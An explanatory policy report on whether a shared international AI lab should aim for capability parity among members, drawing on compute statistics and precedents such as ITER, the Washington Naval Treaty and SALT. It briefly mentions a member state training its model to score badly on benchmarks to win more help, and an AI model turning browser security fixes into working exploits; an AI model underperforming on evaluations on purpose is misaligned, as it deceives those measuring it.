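# Whether a shared international AI lab should seek parity in AI capabilities among its member nations

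## Proposals for a shared international AI lab

A shared international AI lab would be a research body that several states fund and govern together to develop advanced AI for all of them. Researchers have proposed designs since at least 2023, usually modelled on an older joint venture between states: CERN, the European physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider; ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France; or Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites. The designs differ on who may join, what the lab would build and what members would get from it. Any of them would also change the relative strength of the member states, so the lab's founders would have to decide whether to aim for parity, meaning rough equality between states in AI capability.

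### What it takes to build and run a model

The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", which covers the chips and the time spent running them. Skilled people have to combine them. During training, a computer works through a vast body of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until the model performs well. Training uses more compute than any other part of development and often runs on thousands of specialised chips in one data centre. Anyone who holds the trained weights can run the model on their own chips.

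Running a trained model is called inference. The number of copies that can run at once depends on inference capacity, the compute available for running models. A state with a hundred times as many chips as its neighbour can run roughly a hundred times as many copies of the same model, for anything from drug research to finding flaws in software. Companies with closed models keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, while makers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download.

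Sastry and colleagues point out that some of these inputs, namely data, algorithms and trained models, are easy to share and hard to control, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold from others. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A shared lab could send every member the same model weights at almost no cost, but it could not do the same with data centres.

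### Why states might want one

The plainest reason to share a lab is money. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research group's tentative plan, projects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Very few states could pay that alone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds that many of the societies with the most to gain lack the resources, infrastructure and training to use the best systems, and that commercial developers may not build for their needs.

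Another argument for a shared lab is safety. A model from one country may help a criminal in another to make a dangerous chemical or write malware, so national regulation covers only part of the risk. States may also hesitate to regulate if they fear falling behind, and the same fear leads them to develop or deploy AI faster and with less care. A lab with a monopoly on the most advanced work would have more freedom to slow down, and Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months at a time could be worth a great deal. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) makes the case for a joint safety project but warns that it could spread technology with harmful as well as peaceful uses, and could lead companies to do less safety research of their own. Forethought's list of drawbacks to an international project includes bureaucracy and the difficulty of keeping secrets among more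 participants.

Another reason for a shared lab is that countries want a say in how AI is developed. Several proposals target artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. If the United States builds it alone, other countries will have little control over it and at worst could lose all power over their own affairs. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that developing countries already struggle to rein in large technology companies and may suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous systems.

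The leading state's reasons to join are less obvious. Forethought suggests that the United States would gain partners to share the cost, foreign researchers who might otherwise stay away, and priority access to chips and chip-making machines from allied countries. Those allies could also threaten to withhold the machines or to supply China. Forethought concedes that governments are far from considering such threats now, but expects this to change if leaders come to believe that AGI is close.

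### Four designs

"CERN for AI" usually refers to large-scale joint research. Ho and colleagues describe a version called an AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers and engineers compute and access to advanced models for work on technical safety, possibly alongside similar efforts in industry. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* describes a version in which leading nations would exchange insights securely and membership would be carefully limited. Members would receive research results and spend less, but would not necessarily receive a new frontier model.

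The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues in 2023, would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. Its signatories would ban such training everywhere else. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Every country could take part, the United States and China might champion the consortium, and a neutral state such as Singapore might host the lab. Signatories would share the benefits equitably, starting with scientific results such as new medical treatments and later including the economic gains from more general systems. They would not automatically receive the research itself, because the lab would vet it before sharing it, even with member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that open membership makes secrecy harder, and propose wide participation in the ban but narrow participation in the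 most advanced work.

Ho and colleagues also propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would develop or distribute advanced AI. They compare it to Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank. The Collaborative would mainly benefit societies that the commercial market serves badly, by giving them access to working systems. But a general-purpose system useful to a hospital may also be useful to a weapons programme, so it might have to withhold some of what it built. Many recipients would also need better infrastructure and training to benefit much from access.

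"Intelsat for AGI", from Forethought, is the newest and most detailed of the four proposals. It would start with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Other countries and large companies could buy in later, and China would be invited, but not as a founder. Members would invest, receive returns and stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Countries that stayed out but stopped such training would get cheap, restricted access to the models, a share of the equity, trade in AI products and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. If the engineering allows it, each founder would hold only an encrypted part of the model weights, and two-thirds of the founders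 would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole.

The United States would hold a majority of the votes in this plan. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that most of the benefit of an international project comes from giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions, and that leaving the rest to the United States makes the plan easier to agree on and quicker to run. Forethought prefers Intelsat to CERN as a precedent because it expects people to use AGI mainly for commerce, as they did satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* records that Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, before it was privatised in 2001.

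Of the four proposals, MAGIC comes closest to a promise of equality, but its signatories would be sharing the benefits of AI. They could still have very unequal control over the systems and very unequal means of running them.

### Who has the chips and the models

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, according to a widely repeated estimate. This matches May 2025 figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, for the performance of the chip clusters located in each country. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

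Newer estimates put China's share lower. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to work out where chips have gone since 2022. It finds 72% of the compute in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined. The American share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch's series.

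At the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, both of which are substantial. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total compute. On that estimate, China's share of the world total, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, would be closer to 10% than 5%.

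*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's chip supply in November 2026, and about a third of the supply it could use to train its most advanced models. A US rule of 16 November now requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a very small cluster to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk doubts whether the US government will enforce the rule.

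The gap in models is much narrower than the gap in chips. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, and six to seven months for skill in cyber operations in October. These figures measure the lag behind the best public models. The lag behind the true frontier could be greater, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

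The gap between American and Chinese models, when measured in benchmark scores instead of months, depends heavily on the test. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark after a September release. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that a later Chinese model scored 47 points on a broader index, against 65 for the American leader, a shortfall of more than a quarter. The article also cites an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese labs are losing access to rented chips and American companies have made it harder to train new models on the output of theirs. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, also sees advanced chips and memory as the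 constraint on China, and gives little weight to its advantages in electricity and engineers.

A country with no AI industry can already download, for free, a model about as good as the best public one of three months earlier. A shared lab could give it a model as good as the current best public one, and perhaps one as good as those companies have not released. Unless the lab also supplied compute, the country would still have few chips to run the model on.

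### Relative strength

Governments care about these differences partly because of deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making it look too harmful to the attacker or too likely to fail. Deterrence depends on how the two sides compare, so a state can become less secure when a neighbour grows stronger, even if its own strength hasn't changed.

Political scientists call one form of this problem the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to defend itself make another state less safe, even if nobody intends an attack. AI is prone to it because the same skill often serves both defence and attack. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A government that acquires such a model to protect its own networks can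 also use it to break into other people's, and its neighbours cannot easily tell which use it intends.

Suppose a shared lab gives identical model weights to three members. The first already has most of the chips and models nearly as good, so it gains little from the new weights and loses its lead in model quality. The second has large data centres but weaker models, and it gains the most. The third has hardly any chips, so it can run only a few copies and may end up further behind the second than before. States outside the lab fall behind all three, or feel that they have. The founders could treat equality among members as a goal and try to correct such differences, treat it as a side effect and accept whatever balance the sharing produces, or treat it as a danger and try to keep the members from becoming too evenly matched.

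## What equal capability could mean

Founders need to decide which capability they mean before they can aim for parity or try to avoid it. A shared lab could make its members equal in access to models, inference capacity, know-how, the military and economic results they get from AI, or control over the lab's decisions. Members can be equal in any one of these and unequal in the other four.

### Five kinds of parity

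Parity of access means every member can use the same models, from the same date and on the same terms. The terms matter because a lab can offer the same model with different limits, for example by blocking some members from using it for cyber operations. One country could run the lab alone and sell access to its best model to every member at the same price. Access would then be equal, but rich members would buy more of it, only the host's engineers would know how to make the model, and the host would decide what to build next.

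With equal inference capacity, each member can run the same number of copies of a given model for the same length of time. Members may still not have access to the same models, because a lab could build identical data centres in every member state but keep its newest model for the host country. Capacity that is equal between states can also be very unequal between people. If a country of 10 million and a country of 1 billion can each run 300,000 copies, the smaller country has a hundred times as many per person.

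Members have equal know-how if each could rebuild the lab's system alone, given enough compute. This requires the training data, the code and people who remember which methods failed. The model weights are not enough, because they are the result of training and don't explain how to do it. The lab could teach all of this to engineers from every member, but they would return to countries with very different numbers of chips. A member that leaves also keeps its know-how, so this is a possible route to breakout, in which a member uses what it gained from the lab to build a leading programme of its own.

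Equal application means that members gain the same military strength or the same economic output from AI. A member whose laws forbid autonomous weapons might match the others' economic gains but fall behind militarily. These gains depend on armies, factories, laws and the willingness of companies to change how they work, and a lab has little influence over most of these. Members with unequal models and chips could gain equally if the member with the best AI is slow to use it.

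Control is equal if each member has the same influence over what the lab trains, who may use it and when training stops. Giving every member one vote is the obvious way to arrange this. Members could still vote to divide access in proportion to what each pays, which would leave them with equal control but unequal access.

### One model, unequal chips

Suppose three members, A, B and C, run the same model. A has 75% of their combined inference capacity, B has 15% and C has 10%. (The shares for A and B match widely repeated estimates for the United States and China.) If a million copies can run in total, A can run 750,000, B 150,000 and C 100,000. All three have equal access to the model, but A can run five times as many copies as B and seven and a half times as many as C.

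How much this matters depends on the work. If the copies search separate pieces of software for flaws, a search that takes A one day takes B five days and C seven and a half. If each step depends on the one before, extra copies help much less, and the three members may finish at nearly the same time. Some projects also need a minimum number of copies at once. Any of the three members could staff a project that needs 50,000, but only A could staff one that needs 200,000.

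The lab could try to equalise inference capacity by redistributing what exists. Each member would then run about 333,000 copies, and A would give up capacity for about 417,000, more than half of what it has. Raising B and C to A's level would let A keep all its chips but would take new capacity for 1.25 million copies, more than all three members have now. A has little reason to accept redistribution, and somebody would have to pay for the new data centres.

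Equal growth would not close the gap either. If every member doubles its capacity in a year, A can run 1.5 million copies, B 300,000 and C 200,000. The ratios stay the same, but A's lead over B grows from 600,000 copies to 1.2 million. B has to grow faster than A to catch up. If A doubled its capacity every year and B tripled its own, B would match A after about four years.

The lab's founders need to say whether they want members to have equal capabilities or to improve at the same rate. If the lab always gives one member its new models six months before the others, all members improve at the same rate but their capabilities are never equal. Six months may be a small advantage when AI is improving slowly and a very large one when it is improving fast.

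### Members and outsiders

Parity among members is also different from parity between the lab and outside powers. Suppose an outside power, D, can run a million copies of an equally good model, as many as A, B and C combined. If the three will not pool their capacity in a crisis, D has a third more copies than A and ten times as many as C.

A lab may want equal capability among its members and a large lead over everyone else. Forethought proposes that its "Intelsat for AGI" fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to put the project decisively ahead of its competitors. A lab with both aims would try to narrow the gap between China and the United States if China accepted its invitation to join, and to widen it if China declined.

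### Aims that resemble parity

A balance of power exists when no single state is strong enough to dominate the others. This does not require parity. If A, B and C had 40%, 30% and 30% of the chips, they would be unequal, but A would have to worry about B and C acting together. Parity between only some members is also not enough to create a balance. If B and C had 12.5% each and A had 75%, B and C would be equal, but A could still dominate them.

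Benefit sharing gives states some of what AI produces, such as medicines or money, without necessarily giving them the AI. Forethought would reserve 10% of the equity in its proposed project for countries that follow the project's rules, with half divided equally and half by population. A poor country might gain a lot from the income and could spend some of it on chips, but the payment would not by itself give that country a better model or a say in what the lab does.

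Releasing models openly comes closer to parity of access, since anyone can download the same weights. But the lab's rivals can download them too, and the lab cannot take them back. A lab that wanted its members to be equal with one another and ahead of outsiders would have to keep its best weights private.

### Three designs

The table below applies the five kinds of parity to three simple labs. The first offers its members only remote access to models, the second hands over the weights, and the third gives every member an equal vote but has all its data centres in one country.

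| Kind of parity | Remote access only | Weights handed over | Equal votes, one host country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the same models | Yes, while the service runs | Yes at first, but versions may diverge | If members vote for it and the host complies |
| Inference capacity | Yes, if the lab sets equal quotas | No, it depends on each member's chips | If members vote for it and the host complies |
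| Know-how | No | Only in part | Only if all members supply staff |
| Military and economic application | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Control over the lab's decisions | Depends on the voting rules | Depends on the voting rules | On paper, but the host can override it |

Remote access can make inference capacity more equal, because the models run on the lab's own chips. If the lab in the earlier example owned all the compute and set equal quotas, C could run about 333,000 copies instead of 100,000. But every member would depend on the lab to keep the service running, and the people who operate it might be able to read what members send. A defence ministry is unlikely to send its war plans to a server that other governments help to run. Members with good models at home could use those for secret work, while the rest would have to do that work without one.

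Giving each member the model's weights removes this dependence. Each member can run the model in private and adapt it by further training, and no vote can switch it off. But how much a member can use the model then depends on its own chips. A could also put far more compute than C into further training, so the members' versions would grow less equal in capability unless the lab kept replacing them with better ones.

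Equal votes give members less control when all the data centres are in one country. The host government controls the land, the power supply and the police. If it seized the site, it would have the chips, the model weights and probably many of the staff, and the other members could no longer use their votes to control the lab.

Forethought worries about this, and gives the example of the United States taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. Besides splitting the encrypted weights, its plan would put half of the compute outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres. These measures could matter more than votes, which depend on equity. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. But a founder that used a kill switch would only stop the United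 States from running the model at that data centre, and would gain no capability of its own.

### ITER and equal know-how

The states building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, set out to share know-how equally. The project, which aims to show that fusion can produce useful amounts of energy, came out of a 1985 summit between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the aim was to share information in a field where both sides had comparable knowledge and could both gain commercially. An AI lab that included the United States and countries with no AI industry would start from a much less equal position.

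China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union) in 2006. It requires them to share scientific and technological benefits equally for research purposes, and other benefits "on an equitable basis". Members do not have equal control, because when they cannot reach consensus they settle most questions by votes weighted according to their contributions. The total budget and any change in cost sharing need unanimity. Europe pays about 45% of the construction cost and each of the others about 9%.

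An annex to the treaty sets out what members have to share. If a member's programme produces an invention while working for ITER, the other members get a free and permanent licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. They can also license it for commercial fusion on terms at least as good as those for outside companies, but they may have to pay. For trade secrets that a supplier already had, members need only make their "best efforts" to license the secret or to sell the finished part instead. This gap is significant because some of the most useful know-how may be of this kind. Forethought's plan could run into the same problem, since it would contract development out to one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which have their own training methods to protect.

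Members also learn by making things. Each member except Europe supplies nine-tenths of its contribution as parts instead of cash. *The world's largest Erector set* (ITER, 2014) explains that the project's designers wanted every member to build up its own fusion industry in preparation for the next step, a demonstration power plant. They therefore split up even single components. According to ITER, six members' agencies made the conductors for one set of magnets and sent them to winding lines that two agencies had set up. The agencies and their contractors also record inventions in a shared database. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) reports that specialists from every member have met each year since 2009 to discuss how to spread these inventions.

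Some of this has worked. South Korea's programme produced a clamping tool that lets one person do an assembly job that used to take three, and ITER lists it in the database for other members to license. European manufacturers of the reactor's steel vessel drew on the experience of the Korean companies that made the other sections, according to 24 Kanal's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*, a Ukrainian news report from October 2026. Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* reports that ITER has shared more than 10,000 documents, though companies mainly get access through a member's agency.

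The American project office, US ITER (2025), points out that the United States pays 9.09% of construction and 13% of operations and receives all the science. US ITER's *Industry Impact* (2026) counts more than 800 companies in 46 states that have contributed to the American share. The office has an interest in presenting the project favorably, and neither figure measures how much those companies learned.

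Equal rights to know-how have not led to equal application. By February 2026 there were 66 private fusion projects worldwide, with 35 in the United States, 15 in Europe, 7 in China and 4 in Japan, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire*. That leaves five for India, Russia, South Korea and every other country. The count covers only private projects, and state programmes matter a great deal in China. The Chinese state institute ASIPP announced in *New Breakthroughs Achieved in R&D of Fusion Reactor Superconducting Magnets* (2026) that it had tested the world's largest superconducting magnet for a fusion reactor, using only Chinese core technology.

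It is hard to know how much ITER helped with that. But in *International cooperation boosts China's competitiveness in controlled nuclear fusion*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a political adviser describes one of China's own fusion machines partly as a way to absorb ITER's research better. Shared know-how is probably most useful to members that already have laboratories to use it in. Meanwhile, the members have become competitors. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) describes countries around the world, including China, as competing to be the first to commercialise fusion.

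ITER has also been slow and expensive. The partners agreed in 2006 on a ten-year plan costing about €5 billion, and by 2023 the official estimate had passed €20 billion, as Scientific American's *World's Largest Fusion Project Is in Big Trouble, New Documents Reveal* reported. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) gives 2039 as the new date for full operation. The estimated cost of the American share rose from $1.1 billion in 2005 to $3.9 billion in 2013, according to GAO.

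Sharing out the work caused some of this. In 2007 GAO's *Fusion Energy* warned that many of the project's management problems came from coordinating seven members who had to agree on every critical decision. All seven were making tiles for the reactor's inner wall, where a difference of a millimetre could affect the results, and they followed two different building codes. In an Economist article cited by Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, Michel Claessens blames members for insisting on making critical parts themselves, which led to a poor division of the work.

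Other problems would probably have arisen anyway. A change in the material of the inner wall added about $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. ITER's *Vacuum vessel repair* records shape errors in all nine sections of the vessel, both Korean and European, after both manufacturers used the same welding techniques. Scientific American notes that the James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA led, went from a little over $1 billion to more than $10 billion without anything like ITER's division of labour. The ITER organisation admits that its system is often unwieldy but thinks the project would not exist without it. If so, some of the delay came from an arrangement that was needed to persuade seven members to join.

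Such a delay could harm an AI lab much more than a fusion project, because fusion researchers can still use results that arrive ten years late. Open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones, so a shared lab that took an extra year to spread the work among its members might give them a model worse than one they could download for free. The lab could avoid this only if it started far ahead, or if its members had persuaded everyone else to slow down.

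## Measuring parity and keeping it

Even if a lab gave its members equal AI capabilities when it opened, it would still have to show them that they were equal and keep them equal as the technology changed.

### Why AI is hard to count

AI capabilities are harder to measure than a bomber fleet, which a rival can count from photographs of airfields. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting" and that current assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect rival governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

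The usual way to compare two models is to run them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score at the end. The result depends heavily on the tasks, which is partly why estimates of China's lag behind the United States differ so much. Scores also depend on how long a model may work on each task and which tools it may use. If the questions have leaked into the training data, a model may get them right from memory. Once both models get almost everything right, the test can't show which is better.

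Benchmarks also cover only the models that somebody agrees to test. A company or government may have a stronger one that it hasn't released. A member that wanted more help from the lab could train its national model to do badly on the test. The lab could ask to inspect everything its members had, but a model is a set of files, and an inspector can't prove that another one isn't stored somewhere else.

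Chips are easier to count, but the high end of Epoch AI's estimated range for the number smuggled into China is still more than five times the low end.

Even a perfect count of chips would not show how well each member uses them, and neither would a walk through the data centres. Better algorithms let developers train an equally good model with less compute, and a widely repeated estimate puts the gain at about threefold a year. At that rate, a member whose methods were a year ahead could do with 100,000 chips what another member needed 300,000 to do. A six-month lead would be worth about 73,000 extra chips to a member with 100,000.

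Some of the capacity a member counts on might also fail when needed. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its computer systems.

### How an equal start drifts

Suppose two members, A and B, start with the same effective capacity, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the useful work each chip does with its owner's best methods. A's capacity doubles every year and B's triples. B is ahead by 3 to 2 after one year, 9 to 4 after two, and 27 to 8 after three. After *t* years, the ratio of B's capacity to A's is (3/2)^*t*.

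B can pull ahead of A with the same number of chips. Both members could double their chips every year while only B made its methods 1.5 times as efficient each year. After three years, an inspector would find the same number of chips in each country, but B would get almost three and a half times as much out of them as A.

The founders would probably accept small gaps. If they treated any gap up to 20% as parity, the gap between A and B would pass that limit in less than six months. If B's capacity grew by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 3, this would take just under two years. So the lab would need to know its members' growth rates fairly well to decide how often to correct the balance.

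The gap could also widen faster than this. Rendall and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research, so that each generation helps to build the next. When two members grow at the same fixed rate, a 10% lead remains a 10% lead. But suppose each member's growth rate depends on its current capacity, so that its capacity is multiplied each year by one plus its current level. If A starts at 1 and B at 1.1, after three years A reaches 42 and B reaches about 66, and B's lead has grown from 10% to 57%. These numbers are only an illustration, but a small error in the starting balance would matter much more with this kind of growth.

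Real countries would grow at different rates. The United States has a larger share of the world's new compute than of the existing stock, so its lead in chips is growing. Chips need electricity, and a country that takes years to approve a power line may have to leave some idle. Top researchers cluster around a few companies and universities and tend to go where the compute is, so a country that leads in chips can come to lead in researchers too.

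Countries also differ in how fast they adopt AI. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything.

A stronger argument is that competing states cannot distribute AI resources evenly. Research does best in clusters, so spreading it evenly could slow it down. States that host these clusters have reasons to keep their advantage, and can do so by banning exports, claiming ownership of research or restricting who may work on it. They are likely to become more secretive as AI becomes more powerful, which is when sharing would matter most. Even if every state received an equal share of the benefits, those with the data centres and engineers would still have more power.

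This argument shows that an even distribution is unlikely to come about or last by itself. States might still agree to one, since a leading state might accept a smaller advantage in return for money, safety or access to another country's chip-making machines. But that state would have to accept the bargain again every year, while its own companies and ministries told it what it was giving up.

Some gaps in capability between members narrow because open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones, engineers change jobs, and governments spy on each other. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage in AI short-lived. All this mainly spreads models and methods, so parity of access would be much easier to keep than parity of inference capacity. The lab could restore parity of access at any time by giving every member the newest model on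 the same day.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

States have tried before to fix their relative strength by agreement. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large fleets of new battleships, which none of them could easily afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and their aircraft carriers. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives these limits:

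| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ratio for capital ships was 5:5:3:1.67:1.67 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The United States and Britain had parity with each other, as did France and Italy.

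Measuring these fleets was fairly simple. The treaty listed every capital ship that each navy could keep, 18 for the United States and 22 for Britain, and set out how to calculate a ship's tonnage. The British ships on the list came to 580,450 tons and the American ones to 500,650, and the two navies were to reach equality as new ships replaced old ones. The United States gave up 30 existing or planned capital ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

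Equal tonnage would not have meant equal strength in the places where the navies might fight. The United States had two oceans to defend, while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the Pacific. If the United States had divided its capital ships evenly between them, it would have had 262,500 tons in the Pacific against Japan's 315,000. With equal totals and the same split, Japan would have had twice as much there as the United States. Bases mattered too, so the three Pacific powers agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their islands.

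Competition soon moved to the warships whose numbers the treaty didn't cap. The treaty limited these ships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many as it wanted. *Treaty Cruiser*, a history of the ships that resulted, explains that the size limit became a minimum as well as a maximum, and that a race to build cruisers replaced the race to build battleships. The powers met again in Geneva in 1927 and London in 1930 to deal with this.

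Designers also found ways around the definitions. A ship's official tonnage left out fuel and spare water for the boilers, so the British used the spare water to help protect a new battleship against torpedoes. Japan designed an aircraft carrier of under 10,000 tons because carriers that small did not count.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, told the American government in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system" and the abolition or strict limitation of aggressive warships. The Japanese Foreign Office argued that progress in ships, aircraft and other weapons had left the country unable to defend itself under the existing limits, according to a news report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. Japan wanted the same upper limit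 for every country, set as low as possible.

Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, replied that all nations should have equal security but not equal armaments, because their defensive needs differed. Each side was asking for a kind of equality that would make the other feel less safe. The treaty stayed in force until the end of 1936.

The ratio alone does not explain Japan's departure. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and might have left whatever its share had been. Some Japanese officers thought the ratio was a good deal. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, thought it mainly restricted other countries, since the United States could have outbuilt Japan by far more than 5 to 3. A weak member of an AI lab might reason the same way and prefer a fixed, unequal share to an open race. But many Japanese saw the ratio as an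 insult, and it gave opponents of the treaty a simple number to attack.

### SALT and essential equivalence

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. The negotiators mainly counted launchers, such as missile silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could photograph them. Counting warheads would have required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused.

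The first agreement, in 1972, set unequal limits. The Soviet Union could have 1,618 land-based long-range missiles and 62 missile submarines, while the United States could have 1,054 and 44. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, an official Pentagon history, explains that the higher Soviet limits made up for better American technology. American missiles were more accurate, and some carried MIRVs, multiple warheads that could each hit a different target.

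The Soviet missiles had greater throw-weight, meaning they could carry heavier payloads. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* estimated that the Soviet Union needed three of its largest missiles, with a combined yield of 75 megatons, to hit the same targets as one American missile with three warheads and a yield of 0.6 megatons.

This balance did not last long. The agreement let both sides improve their missiles, and the Soviet Union successfully tested its first MIRV in August 1973. It could now expect to have both more launchers than the United States and similar missile technology. An AI lab would run the same risk if it gave extra chips to a member with poor algorithms, because that member could keep the chips after its algorithms caught up.

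American officials wanted the next agreement to provide "essential equivalence", but they disagreed about what to count:

- James Schlesinger, who became defense secretary in 1973, wanted roughly equal throw-weight.
- The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the deputy defense secretary, William Clements, wanted equal totals of missiles and bombers, and an equal right to heavy missiles.
- Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was more interested in limiting MIRVs, and would have let the Soviet Union keep more launchers in return.

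According to the OSD Historical Office, Kissinger asked whether equality meant an equal ability to strike first, an equal ability to strike back, equal numbers of launchers and warheads, or an equal ability to destroy the other country. A Pentagon task force argued in 1974 that even equal arsenals might not amount to parity, because the Soviet Union had more targets for the United States to hit. Harvard professor Paul Doty, quoted in Time, observed that American hawks argued from throw-weight and doves from warheads.

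The definition later became even harder to check. In *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Jones lists conditions that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had given Congress in January 1978. One was that the Soviet Union should not be able to use its nuclear forces for political leverage, and another was that nuclear stability should hold in a crisis. Nobody could verify either by counting missiles. Jones also thought that essential equivalence would suffer if the Soviet Union created the impression that the balance was moving in its favour.

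SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, set equal limits for both sides. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Up to 1,320 of these could be launchers for MIRVed missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. No more than 1,200 could be launchers for MIRVed missiles, and no more than 820 of those could be on land. Each side could choose its own mix within these limits.

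Two sides could have equal numbers of launchers and still differ greatly in firepower. If each had 300 missiles, but one side's carried ten warheads apiece and the other's carried three, the first would have 3,000 warheads and the second 900. Edward Rowny, the general who represented the Joint Chiefs at the talks, complains in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the treaty let only the Soviet Union have heavy missiles. He puts the resulting Soviet advantage at about 3 to 1 in warheads on land-based missiles and 3.5 to 1 in throw-weight. Rowny opposed the treaty, and his figures leave out submarines and bombers, where the United States was stronger.

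The two sides also argued about which weapons to count. The Soviet Union said its new Backfire bomber was not a heavy bomber, and the United States eventually agreed not to count it as one. Croker (2012) describes the Backfire as one of several "gray area" weapons that could do more than one job and did not fit easily into the talks. A memo in the Ford Library warned that an agreement that left out the Backfire would seem unequal and would divide the administration from its own allies. Many AI systems would fall into a similar gray area, since the same model can write software for a bank and look for flaws in an enemy's network.

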